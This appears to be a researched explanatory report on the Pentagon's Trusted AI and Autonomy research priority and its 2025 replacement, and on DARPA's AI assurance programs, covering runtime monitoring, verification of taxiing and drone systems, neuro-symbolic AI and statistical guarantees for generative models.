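# The Pentagon's Trusted AI and Autonomy area and DARPA's AI assurance programs

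## What was the Trusted AI and Autonomy area, and what replaced it?

Trusted AI and Autonomy was one of fourteen "critical technology areas" that the United States Department of Defense named as research priorities in February 2022. It covered artificial intelligence, machine learning and machines that act with little human control, such as drones and robotic vehicles, and emphasized evidence that soldiers could rely on these technologies. In November 2025 the department cut the list to six areas and replaced Trusted AI and Autonomy with "Applied Artificial Intelligence".

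The list belongs to the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Since 2025 the department has also called itself the Department of War, so its documents abbreviate the Under Secretary's office as OUSD(R&E) before the change and OUSW(R&E) after it. The post dates from 2018, when the department split its acquisition and technology office in two on orders from Congress, which wanted a separate leader for research. The Under Secretary also oversees DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, according to *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress. DARPA funds high-risk military research through programs of limited length, each under a program manager. Its own programs on dependable AI included Assured Autonomy, ANSR, AI Forward and AIQ. Standing directives and a January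 2026 memorandum determine how far the Under Secretary directs that work.

Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence such as proofs, tests and monitoring, that a system will behave as specified. For example, an uncrewed boat might steer using a camera and a neural network that detects other vessels, under a specification that requires it to stay 200 meters away from them. Avoiding ten ships in a demonstration is weak evidence that it will do so, since fog or an oddly shaped hull might cause the network to make a mistake on the eleventh. The evidence would be stronger with test records from many kinds of weather, a proof that the steering software keeps the required distance whenever the network's estimates of where other vessels are are accurate to within 50 meters, and a monitor that stops the boat when the image looks unlike the training data.

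A research result transitions when it passes to an organization that will develop, buy or use it. If a university team writes that monitor and the Navy installs it in the boats it is buying, the monitor has transitioned. Officials had generally counted only cases like this, in which a technology enters a military acquisition program. GAO reports that in August 2022 three under secretaries signed a memorandum widening the term to include fielding a new capability and handing a technology to industry or another government agency. Interpreting a count of transitions therefore requires knowing which definition was used.

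### A priority with an official attached

The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021 required the Under Secretary to identify the technologies critical to the National Defense Strategy and to designate a senior official for each, who would coordinate research and maintain a roadmap. Heidi Shyu, Under Secretary in the Biden years, named the fourteen technology areas in a memorandum of February 1, 2022, *USD(R&E) Technology Vision for an Era of Competition* (OUSD(R&E), 2022). Press accounts tend to date the list a year late. Breaking Defense's *DoD R&E chief says Pentagon will trim 'critical technology' list* gives 2023, and *Department of Defense Narrows R&D Priorities List* (McKenzie, 2025) traces the list to a 2023 strategy document that repeated it.

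Shyu sorted the areas into three groups:

- **Seed areas of emerging opportunity:** biotechnology, quantum science, future generation wireless technology (FutureG) and advanced materials.
- **Effective adoption areas**, where a lively commercial market already existed: trusted AI and autonomy, human-machine interfaces, microelectronics, advanced computing and software, space technology, integrated network systems-of-systems, and the generation and storage of renewable energy.
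- **Defense-specific areas:** directed energy (laser and microwave weapons), hypersonics, and integrated sensing and cyber.

An earlier list of modernization priorities had separate entries for AI and autonomy. Shyu merged them and added the word "trusted". She explained the word only briefly, saying that trusted AI and trusted autonomous systems were "imperative to dominate future conflicts" and that as the technology matured the department would "focus on evidence-based AI-assurance and enabling operational effectiveness". The memorandum doesn't include a standard for that evidence or a budget for producing it.

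A critical technology area was a declared priority rather than an agency. The principal director who led it drew up a roadmap and advised the Under Secretary on whether the armed services' budgets matched it, but the services controlled their own research money. The Under Secretary's staff told GAO that they saw only top-line budget figures and generally had less than two weeks to review them. One official estimated that data collection by the Under Secretary's office captured 70 to 80 percent of the services' technology projects. When a service would not invest as the staff wished, they had to rely on persuasion.

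Because of that arrangement, the one very large sum reported for the area does not show how much the principal director could spend. In slides for an April 2024 briefing, NDIA's *FY25 DoD S&T Budget Priorities* (2024), Shyu put trusted AI and autonomy at $4.9 billion of a $17.2 billion request for science and technology, more than any other area. The figure covers research across the whole department, including DARPA, and an algorithm still in beta testing sorted the research into areas, so it is only a rough measure of how much military research touched on AI.

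### What the area ran

The area's principal director was Kimberly Sablon, a former Army research physicist. Her best-documented project is the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE), which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute coordinated. The center was due to start before the end of September 2023 with about $20 million, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on 'calibrated trust' in AI*. Sablon expected to continue the project through fiscal year 2024 and hoped for money in the 2025 budget.

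Trust is calibrated when a person relies on a machine about as much as its performance justifies. A gunner can trust targeting software too much, by accepting every target it proposes, or too little, by switching off a good system. Sablon wanted researchers, testers and acquisition officials to agree on a standard way to measure this calibration and to produce evidence of assurance, so that companies would know what they had to show.

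*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, by Short, Cady and colleagues, describes how an Army laboratory took on the task of developing standards for measuring calibrated trust in AI-enabled weapons. The researchers gathered responses from more than 80 soldiers in table-top exercises, force-on-force exercises, simulations and engineering events. Such measurements can show whether a crew relies on a system too heavily, but determining whether the system is trustworthy requires the tests and proofs described above. In April 2025, Mellinger, Brooks and colleagues (2025) issued CaTE's main publication, a guidebook on the development, testing and evaluation of lethal autonomous weapon systems.

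The main evidence for Sablon's other projects is two sets of undated slides. The earlier set, OUSD(R&E)'s *Secure, Robust and Scalable AI/Autonomy*, almost certainly dates from September 2023. SERC, the research center that hosts the slides, lists her as a keynote speaker on September 27 in the program for its *AI4SE & SE4AI Workshop 2023* (2023), and the slides describe CaTE as something her office was just setting up.

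In that talk she described five pilot AI Hubs, which she called capability incubators. They covered electro-optical and infrared imagery, sonar, signals intelligence, modelling and reasoning, and maneuver. She meant to extend them to radar, lidar and hyperspectral imagery "as funding allows". She also proposed common infrastructure, with shared standards and development tools, where military laboratories could pool data that each had kept to itself.

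The later slides, OUSD(R&E)'s *Cognitive Autonomy*, describe AI Passport, which dealt with the same problem of scattered work. Their content matches a conference appearance on August 9, 2024, described in OUSD(R&E)'s *The Importance of AI* (2024). AI Passport is a software framework through which separate organizations can share datasets, models and evaluations. Each keeps its own development tools and publishes descriptions in an agreed format (metadata) so that the others can find and use what it has. A company could adapt its tools to the specification and connect to an existing node or set up its own. Two experimental nodes were running, one on a high-performance computer open to international partners and one on Air Force Research Laboratory systems for government staff and contractors. The sharing of evaluations is the part closest to assurance, because a second user can see how a model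 performed in the first user's tests, although this leaves open what score is good enough.

In both talks Sablon also called for continuous adversarial testing, in which testers act as the enemy, for example by corrupting training data or disguising an object so that the software misidentifies it. This testing would run from early development through deployment, whereas the usual practice is a single round of tests before fielding. She argued that armies have always used deception and that AI would let an opponent vary it faster. In 2023 she listed a team for this work, and in 2024 she spoke of a testbed. Neither set of slides includes a result from this testing, or a cost for the testbed, the Hubs or AI Passport.

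### From fourteen areas to six

Sablon left before the list changed. By May 14, 2025, she was chief technology officer of Riverside Research (2025), a national security nonprofit. That August, Emil Michael, the new Under Secretary, complained to reporters that his predecessors had added areas and never removed any, so "the criticality gets diluted" (quoted in Breaking Defense).

On November 17, 2025, Michael announced six areas: applied artificial intelligence, biomanufacturing, contested logistics technologies (supplying forces under attack), quantum and battlefield information dominance, scaled directed energy, and scaled hypersonics. "Fourteen priorities in truth means no priorities at all," he said in a video, according to Breaking Defense's *From lasers to logistics*. His office had judged the old areas by whether they fit Secretary Pete Hegseth's priorities, suited "sprints" that deliver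 something within 12 to 36 months, and needed coordination at the Under Secretary's level. McKenzie reported that he would leave long-term innovation to DARPA and basic research to universities. In *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Michael (2026) added that each area now had "a single, accountable and empowered senior official".

The argument that a shorter list improves focus is reasonable enough. The argument that it improves accountability is weaker, because the 2021 law already required a senior official for every area, and the principal directors filled that role. Three of the six new leaders had been principal directors, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO picks six defense tech vets to lead critical technology areas* (2026). The principal directors lacked leverage over the services' budgets, and shortening the list does not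 provide it. GAO urged Congress to consider letting the Under Secretary certify whether the services' research budgets are adequate. The services objected that this would cause delay and extra work, but a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee proposed granting the power in its text for the fiscal 2027 defense bill.

CaTE published a guidebook about nineteen months after its planned launch, well within Michael's limit. This suggests that assurance research can fit a preference for sprints, even though a test standard is not a capability that a unit can take into the field.

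None of these reasons concerns the word "trusted", but the emphasis did change. In its one-page description of the new areas, OUSW(R&E) (2025) presents building AI into command-and-control systems as the way to achieve "decision superiority". Michael told the subcommittee that GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI platform, had drawn 1.4 million users in five months. He said an Army corps had used it to write a full operations order for an exercise in six weeks, a job that used to take six to nine months. Neither account of Applied AI mentions trust or assurance. The area's name no longer includes autonomy either, though Michael placed autonomous delivery under contested logistics.

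The trusted AI work may continue under another name. The office said that it would keep investing in technologies outside the six, and DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pares down list of critical emerging technology areas* suggested that Applied AI could absorb the trusted AI efforts, though this was the reporter's inference. The mergers that the office confirmed to Breaking Defense were those of quantum, FutureG, and integrated sensing and cyber. The 2021 law requires the senior official, the roadmap and the annual report to Congress only for areas on the list, so it stopped requiring them for trusted AI and autonomy when that area was removed.

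Critics have worried more about who will test the AI the department is now adopting so quickly than about the label. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, agree that many of the old barriers had to go. But the department's AI strategy of January 2026 created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute, and it called for adopting leading commercial models within 30 days of their release. In May the department went from one authorized supplier of such models to eight on its most highly classified networks, but they write that evaluation did not grow to match. They expect the haste to backfire, because operators will learn to distrust a model and work around it if nobody has mapped how it fails. This is again the problem of calibrated trust, in this case too little trust. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 made assurance one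 of its four pillars, but named no office to provide it and directed no funding to it. Sablon's area had been responsible for providing assurance, at least on paper.

Her old post seems to have lapsed. The office said in November 2025 that it was not reassigning any principal directors, but she had already left. OUSW(R&E)'s *R&E Leadership* page, which dates from after the renaming, still lists principal directors for hypersonics, biotechnology, space technology, and advanced computing and software, but none for trusted AI and autonomy. On January 29, 2026, the office announced Cameron Stanley as leader of the AI area in OUSW(R&E)'s *Senior Officials Announced for the War Department's Six CTAs* (2026). Two weeks earlier, Stanley had become head of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the department's adoption of AI. Stanley is therefore responsible for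 both the pace of adoption and whatever assurance work the area still does.

The fate of the projects is less clear. Michael did not mention CaTE, the Hubs or AI Passport in his 2026 testimony, and the latest known CaTE publication is the April 2025 guidebook. In 2023 Sablon told DefenseScoop that the CDAO, whose mission includes test and evaluation, might take the center's standards "to the next level". Stanley is well placed to do that, but there is no public sign so far that the CDAO has taken up the standards.

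## How did Assured Autonomy and ANSR try to make autonomous systems dependable?

DARPA was working on AI assurance well before Shyu's 2022 list. It announced Assured Autonomy in August 2017 and asked for proposals for ANSR (Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning) in June 2022. Sandeep Neema managed the first program and launched the second. Assured Autonomy produced tools for checking and supervising ordinary neural networks, while ANSR tried to build a different kind of AI that would be easier to check.

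### Assurance that continues after deployment

Aviation authorities certify software before it flies. Collins Aerospace, whose engineers worked on Assured Autonomy, said on the program's website that this requires developers to completely specify a component's correct behavior and verify it before operation. Military aircraft programs refer to the same process.

This works for an autopilot made of hand-written rules, but not for a learning-enabled component, such as a neural network that reads camera images, because its behavior comes from data and nobody can write down the right output for every image. If the network keeps learning in service, the test results soon become outdated. According to DARPA's official program description, *Assured Autonomy*, existing methods assume that a system stops learning at deployment, and most standards assume a human operator.

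DARPA's approach was "continual assurance", in which engineers assure a system provisionally at design time, then monitor and update that assurance while the system operates. This could apply, for example, to an aircraft that steers itself along a runway using a camera and a neural network.

The work starts with formal verification, in which engineers write a mathematical model of the aircraft and its steering software and prove that a property holds in every situation the model allows. As with the uncrewed boat described earlier, the proof usually holds only while the network's estimates stay within some margin of error.

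During operation, a monitor checks for unfamiliar images, which may push the network outside that margin. If it detects one, it can switch control to a simpler backup that brakes.

The assurance case ties these together in a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. If the monitor's logs show repeated alarms at dusk, the evidence no longer supports the claim that the network works in all daylight. Engineers must then restrict the aircraft to other hours or collect new evidence. Collins Aerospace and its partners worked on assurance cases that a computer can check, which would make such gaps easier to spot.

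### How a monitor decides that an image is unusual

A conformal monitor is one way to decide when an input is too strange to trust. Engineers choose a function that scores how unusual an image is, for example by its distance from the nearest training images. They run it on a calibration set of ordinary images that the network never trained on, and keep the scores. For each new image, the monitor then computes

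p = (calibration scores at least as high as the new score + 1) / (calibration scores + 1).

Suppose, for example, that there are 99 calibration scores and 4 of them are at least as high as the new one. Then p = (4 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.05. If the engineers set the alarm to go off when p is 0.05 or lower, the new score triggers it.

If the new image comes from the same conditions as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5 percent chance of landing in the top five. A low p is therefore evidence that conditions have changed, but about one ordinary image in twenty will also set off the alarm. At ten images a second, that is a false alarm every two seconds on average, so a practical monitor has to look for runs of low values or use a stricter threshold. With 99 calibration scores, p can never fall below 0.01, so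 a threshold stricter than that needs a larger calibration set.

A low p also doesn't prove that the network has made a mistake, since its output for a strange image may still be correct. The network can still be wrong when p is high, because an image that the scoring function rates as ordinary may contain something the network misinterprets.

### The taxiing aircraft

The best-documented experiment from Assured Autonomy tested TaxiNet, a prototype taxiing system that Boeing built for the program. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centerline and its heading. A hand-written controller turns those estimates into steering. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested the system in a flight simulator (*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, 2020) using VerifAI, a toolkit introduced in *VERIFAI*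 (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019). VerifAI generates simulated tests from a formal description of the environment and checks each run against a formal specification.

Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline. Because the researchers wanted to start some runs up to 8 meters away, they used a weaker version for most tests:

◇[0,10] □ (CTE ≤ 1.5)

CTE, the cross-track error, is the aircraft's distance from the centerline in meters. The symbol □ means "from then on" and ◇[0,10] means "at some moment in the first ten seconds". The aircraft therefore had ten seconds to get within 1.5 meters of the centerline and stay there until the 30-second run ended. The researchers varied the starting position and angle, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. Boeing did not tell the Berkeley team which images it had used for training, so the team could not aim its tests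 at known gaps in the training data.

In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the specification only 55 percent of the time, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1 percent of runs. When the researchers replayed failed runs with the true position in place of the network's estimate, the aircraft met the specification every time, which showed that the network had caused the failures rather than the controller.

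Some causes of TaxiNet's errors were easy to guess, such as dim light in the early morning and a spot where a second runway crossed the first and hid its markings. It was harder to see why TaxiNet did very well at noon but badly on clear afternoons. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after midday. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic afternoon results disappeared.

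They then retrained the network on new sets of simulated images, each the same size as the original set.

| Version of TaxiNet | Runs that met the specification | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly varied conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra images of the runway's start and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

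Retraining fixed the problems with shadows and early mornings. At the crossing, the best version still tended to drift several meters off course, and on the rest of the runway it did worse than the other retrained versions. Further training the 82 percent version on additional images of the crossing lowered its success rate to 73 percent. The researchers wrote that a 14 percent failure rate is "clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system", though Boeing never intended to deploy this prototype.

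These results are from 2020 and are weak evidence of how well a network trained today would taxi. Thousands of random runs can expose failures but can't show that none remain, though later researchers have checked every case for some much smaller systems. The study also didn't test the program's hardest promise, assuring systems that learn while operating, because the engineers retrained TaxiNet only between tests.

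### Field trials, and what a proof leaves out

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes how other teams tested the tools on three real vehicles at the end of the program's first phase. On a small Boeing test aircraft, the software detected an obstacle, steered around it, and stopped the aircraft when the researchers obscured the camera. HRL Laboratories drove an Army test vehicle, a Polaris MRZR, along a planned path with obstacles. Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an underwater vehicle that inspected structures on the seafloor without a map. DARPA published no failure rates with these accounts, so they show that the tools can run on real hardware but not how often the tools work.

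A proof holds only for the environment in the model. If the engineers had modeled the runway without shadows, even a flawless proof would not have covered clear afternoons. To address this, HRL's researchers paired computer-checked safety proofs with a monitor that measures how far the real system deviates from the mathematical model. The resulting claim is that the vehicle is safe while the model fits, and that the monitor will detect when it stops fitting. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and Kang, 2026) also seeks to connect testing, verification and evidence from operation, and argues that assurance practices are still too fragmented to support guarantees about whole systems.

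HRL's reply is good for a taxiing aircraft, which can stop, but weaker for an aircraft in flight or a vehicle under fire, where there may be no safe fallback. The monitor can also miss a change, as the conformal example shows. DARPA accepted part of the criticism in *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), its solicitation for the follow-on program. The agency credited Assured Autonomy with useful tools for verification, monitoring and assurance cases, but added that a system that keeps falling back on its safety routine will fail at its mission. Engineers who found a defect in a network could do little except retrain it, with no guarantee that this would work.

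### ANSR and the case for built-in rules

ANSR's premise was that neural networks are brittle because they lack background knowledge. When DARPA (2022) announced the program, it said that engineers can assure older AI systems built on rules and logic, but that those systems handle real-world uncertainty badly. Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with rules and logic.

DARPA called a system trustworthy if it met three conditions:

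- It is robust to disturbances, both those that occur naturally in its field and those that an adversary creates.
- An assurance framework supports it by gathering different kinds of evidence about safety and risk.
- Its behavior is predictable with respect to a specification and models of "fitness".

Symbolic knowledge could help a drone that is looking for a red car, for example. A neural network on its own might output "red car, 93 percent". A neuro-symbolic system would turn that into a statement about an object with a type, color and position, and check it against rules, such as that cars don't float in the air or sit inside walls, and that the drone may not enter certain zones. Engineers can inspect those rules and prove that a planned route avoids the forbidden zones on the map. But the perception network's output is still uncertain, so they can't prove that the object is a car.

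DARPA wanted to integrate neural networks and symbolic reasoning more deeply than by attaching rules to a network. It envisioned training that alternates between fitting the data and searching for equations or small programs that reproduce the data. Analysts could then check those programs against a specification. DARPA cited a 2020 prototype by Anderson and colleagues that learned a control policy as a short program and did not crash in a new environment.

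The program had four technical areas. Teams in the first would design the algorithms. Teams in the second would find the "assured regions", the situations in which an algorithm provably meets its specification, and estimate the risk outside them. The third area would supply the drone, the simulator and the missions, and the fourth was a red team that would attack the other teams' claims. DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) named the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory as the red team and listed eight organizations for the algorithms, including SRI International, Monash University, Vanderbilt and Collins Aerospace.

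All of them worked toward one mission, in which a soldier marks an area in a crowded city and a drone surveys it unaided to build a "common operating picture", a shared map of who and what is where. The drone would also carry an "effects payload", a military term that can cover weapons, and a human supervisor would control its use.

DARPA planned 18 months for separate components in simulation, 15 months for combining them and 15 months for live exercises at military sites. It wanted a tenfold improvement over current baselines, and less than 5 percent loss of performance when the red team changed the scene. A system that finds 80 of 100 targets in familiar scenes would have to find about 76 in altered ones. The tenfold target has to refer to something like errors or time, because DARPA projected 60 percent accuracy for existing object recognition, which can't rise tenfold.

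### What the funded teams measured

Keno, Pioch and colleagues built ANSR's test environment, HAMERITT, and described it in *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (2024). For the program's first evaluation, HAMERITT generated more than 9,000 variations of a drone search in a simulated suburb, with snow, fog, wind and camera noise. Each scenario included images for the neural part of a system and written facts for the symbolic part, such as "there is a garage to the right of the car".

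*NEUSIS* (Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) describes a complete search system that the Monash team tested in this environment. The drone had five minutes to find particular cars and had to report each car's position to within 5 meters. NEUSIS found 61.8 percent of the targets, compared with 29.6 percent for a baseline that combined a standard vision model with a standard route planner.

The comparisons between versions are more informative than the headline figure. NEUSIS includes a symbolic "world model", which combines sightings over time and rejects physically impossible ones. Without it, the success rate was 40.3 percent. Adding the same world model to a version with the baseline planner barely changed the rate (36.2 to 36.3 percent). The symbolic knowledge helped when the planner could act on it. This supports ANSR's idea of close integration, but the system still missed almost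 four targets in ten, even though it began each mission with a correct map of buildings, trees and roads. A doubling is also well short of tenfold. These figures measure performance in a simulator, which is a different kind of evidence from a proof.

In its 2022 solicitation, DARPA called the trend toward ever larger neural networks unsustainable and poorly suited to military needs. Its own teams still used large networks. NEUSIS uses a large language model to write the code that guides its visual reasoning, and SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* describes TrinityNS, a system that combines foundation models (large general-purpose networks) with logic programming.

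The closest recent example of the kind of proof ANSR wanted comes from Vanderbilt, though its connection to ANSR's funding is unclear. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that verifies behavior trees, which are diagrams of the checks and actions robots use to decide what to do next. In one test, a neural network steered a drone around 22 obstacles on a 10-by-10 grid. The network's input was four whole numbers, the coordinates of the drone and the goal, so there were only 10,000 possible inputs. The tool ran the network on every input, stored the outputs in a table, and used a model checker (a program that explores every state a system can reach) to examine the table together with the rest of the drone's logic.

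The researchers checked two networks, one with 100 percent accuracy on its training data and one with 99.95 percent. They proved that neither would ever steer the drone into an obstacle. They also proved that the drone always reaches a reachable goal with the first network, but with the second, the model checker found a case in which the drone stops and never moves again. Ordinary testing could easily miss this failure, because an error rate of one in 2,000 looks negligible. No check took longer than 34 seconds.

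The technique is exact but doesn't extend to cameras. Even a black-and-white image of 8 by 8 pixels has 2^64 possible values, about 18 billion billion, far too many for a table. BehaVerify has other modes for larger inputs, but the researchers did not use them in these experiments. Proofs are also limited to the properties that somebody thinks to specify. Serbinowska and colleagues recreated a drone controller from earlier research, whose specification had not covered the battery, and found that the drone could fail to land when its battery was critically low.

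### Status, and who has the tools

ANSR should be near its end. Its three phases run until about January 2027, counting from the January 2023 start date in the solicitation. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) lists budgets of $9.6 million, $14 million and $19 million for fiscal years 2023 to 2025, then $4 million for 2026. It attributes the drop to a budget realignment and probably to the program's approaching completion. There is no public report so far of the live exercise planned for the end of the program.

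DARPA's newer CLARA program also combines machine learning with automated reasoning, and its participants must produce open-source software, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*. DARPA (2026) told bidders that it did not expect to supply them with foundation models. The separate AIQ program deals with guarantees for generative AI.

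Boeing, Northrop Grumman and the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center, which took part in the Assured Autonomy trials, are the program's documented users. They ran the tools on test vehicles, and Neema said at the time that important work remained before any real-world deployment. DARPA also set up a public portal, Assured Autonomy, to offer the tools to commercial and defense developers, but this doesn't show that developers adopted them. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) posted a description of the program, *Assured Autonomy* (2022), which shows interest but not use.

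Some of the work carried over into later research. Keno and colleagues planned to generate ANSR scenarios with Scenic, the language that Fremont and colleagues had extended for the taxiing study. Both programs helped fund the research behind *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), a report on a contest for tools that prove properties of neural networks. The report lists the same ANSR contract number as Vanderbilt University's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*.

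ANSR's military recipients are still mostly prospective. Keno and colleagues planned to reach the Defense Department and the police by connecting the drone's operating picture to tak.gov, a mapping and awareness platform that military and civilian organizations already use. The Army Cyber Institute at West Point received $1 million of a $6.4 million award for TrinityNS, but as a research partner rather than a user of the technology (Dower-Rogers, *ACI team receives $1 million of $6.4 million DARPA award*, 2023). West Point hoped its position would help pass the technology on to the Army, but there is no public sign yet that an Army unit has received it.

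## What did AI Forward start, and can AIQ give guarantees about generative AI?

Assured Autonomy and ANSR dealt mainly with vehicles, and engineers can often specify what a vehicle should do, such as stay near a runway's centerline. Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, is harder to specify because users can ask it for almost anything. In 2023 DARPA gathered ideas about trustworthy AI through its AI Forward initiative. In 2024 it launched AIQ (Artificial Intelligence Quantified) to find out whether mathematics can guarantee what a generative model is able to do.

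### AI Forward

About 200 people from companies, universities and government attended two AI Forward workshops in summer 2023, according to DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*. DARPA asked them to brainstorm new directions for AI research that would lead to trustworthy systems for national security. It expected three areas to matter most: theory about what AI can do and the limits of a given system, methods for engineering systems that work outside the laboratory, and teamwork between people and machines.

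AI Forward was a search for research directions, so it had no technical targets like ANSR's. The ideas it produced were meant to inform "AI Exploration" awards, DARPA's fast route for testing a new concept. These projects start within three months of the announcement, and researchers then have 18 months to find out whether the concept is feasible.

DARPA does not name any award that came out of the workshops, and no public account seems to trace one to them, so there are no results by which to judge the initiative. AIQ fits the theory theme well, but DARPA does not credit the workshops with it, and AIQ's three-year plan is twice as long as an AI Exploration project.

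### What AIQ set out to test

In DARPA's *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024), program manager Patrick Shafto argued that evaluators have no reason to assume an AI's skills carry over from one wording of a question to another, as people's usually do, since slightly rewording a question can completely change the AI's answer. DARPA's solicitation, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), proposed to test the hypothesis that mathematical methods, combined with better measurement and modeling, "will allow guaranteed quantification of AI capabilities".

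DARPA also blamed poor scoring for some of the surprises in AI. Researchers had reported abilities that seemed to appear suddenly once models grew large enough, but Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo traced such jumps to the choice of metric in a 2023 paper that DARPA cited. For example, a model might score a point only if it gets all five digits of an answer right. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 50 to 70 to 90 percent and the errors are independent, its score rises from 3 to 17 to 59 percent, which makes steady progress look sudden.

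The program covers three levels of capability:

- **A specific problem.** A team tests a model on some questions and predicts how it will do on close variants, such as a reworded arithmetic problem.
- **A class of problems.** The team predicts performance across a whole kind of task, such as drawing logical conclusions from legal texts. This level also covers tasks that combine several skills.
- **A natural class of problems.** Here the team starts from the task and works out which model or design suits it. DARPA's example was whether Llama or Phi-2, two openly available language models, would do better at logical reasoning.

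Theory teams derive the mathematics and write software that turns it into predictions. Evaluation teams check those predictions at scale on open models, including at least one besides Llama, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion. DARPA barred every organization from working on both kinds of team, even as a subcontractor, so no team evaluates its own theory.

For specific problems, a prediction should fall within 5 percent of the test result. If a model answers 80 percent of the held-back questions correctly, the theory team should have predicted between 76 and 84 percent. For classes of problems, the evaluators measure how well the team predicts the model's responses. For natural classes, they ask the team to choose the model that will perform best.

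The target applies to the prediction, so a team can meet it with a model that fails half the time, as long as the team predicted the failures. AIQ's "guaranteed performance" therefore means performance that users can know in advance, whether good or bad. Meeting the target would be evidence from tests, not proof that the predictions will always be that close.

### How a guarantee differs from a benchmark score

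A benchmark score measures how a model did on a fixed set of questions, while a guarantee is a claim about inputs nobody has tried, together with the conditions under which the claim holds. The following example is an illustration, not an AIQ result.

Suppose a model that sorts messages by urgency handles 300 randomly chosen messages without a failure. Its score is 100 percent, but its true failure rate, p, may not be zero. The chance of 300 independent successes is (1 − p)^300. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

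(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

If the failure rate were above 1 percent, a clean run this long would happen less than one time in twenty. The testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent. A headquarters that receives 10,000 messages a day could still see about 100 failures daily. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 clean trials.

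The bound holds only for messages drawn the same way as those in the trials. It no longer applies if the headquarters starts working with allies who use different abbreviations, or if an enemy writes messages designed to fool the model. The trials also have to be independent. Testing 30 versions of each of ten messages gives 300 results, but much less evidence than testing 300 independently drawn messages.

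A theory about the model itself could extend the claim to inputs that the testers did not sample. One tool that DARPA suggested is Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a quantity can change:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y)

Here f(x) could be the probability that the model answers question x correctly, d(x, y) the distance between two questions, and L the limit. If the model is right 95 percent of the time on a tested question and L is 0.1, it must be right at least 75 percent of the time on any question two units away, even one that an enemy picked. But somebody has to establish L, and if a slight rewording can change the answer completely, as Shafto said, L may be so large that the guarantee is useless.

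### What researchers have proved and measured so far

Kitware, a software company, won a $3.7 million contract to evaluate the theories, according to its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). It is building a toolkit called MAGNET that compares the theory teams' predictions with how current models perform on large datasets. Kitware also designed "evaluation cards" that record each claim and its constraints and serve as a contract between developers and evaluators. Filling in a card makes it harder for a team to adjust its claim after seeing the results.

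SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025) records a $1,768,725 award to SRI International in May 2025 but does not describe SRI's task. Researchers at the University of Maryland and New York University received another DARPA award, worth $1.8 million. They want to guarantee that language models stay consistent when prompts change, cope with unfamiliar tasks and resist attack, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*. Those aims match AIQ's, though the university does not name the program.

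The clearest AIQ-funded result is in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (Helm, Johnson and Priebe, 2026), which describes a method for predicting a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to a few of the questions. The method uses stored answers from other models that have already taken the full test. It converts every answer into a list of numbers, measures how far apart the models' answers are, and places models with similar answers close together on a map. It then uses the new model's position on the map to predict its score.

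Their theorem relies on a Lipschitz condition, an idea that DARPA's solicitation had credited to Priebe. The simplest version of the method gives the new model the score of its nearest neighbor on the map, and the error is then at most

γ × (2c + δ).

The distance to the neighbor is δ, c is the largest error in placing any model on the map, and γ limits how fast scores can change across the map. More reference models reduce δ, and more stored answers reduce c. With enough of both, the prediction is more accurate than scoring the new model on the sampled questions alone. The theorem assumes that γ exists and that the reference models eventually cover every kind of model. It doesn't specify how many reference models and stored answers are enough for a particular new model.

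The researchers then tested a version that fits a line through all the reference models instead of copying the nearest one. They used up to 95 models and excluded the new model's whole family each time, so the method could not rely on closely related models. The table gives the average error in percentage points for two benchmarks, LegalBench (legal reasoning) and MATH.

| Method | LegalBench, 4 questions | LegalBench, 64 questions | MATH, 4 questions | MATH, 64 questions |
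|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the other models' average | 9.3 | 9.3 | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| Score the sampled questions | 19.6 | 4.8 | 16.7 | 3.9 |
| Use the map | 6.8 | 3.4 | 10.5 | 7.0 |

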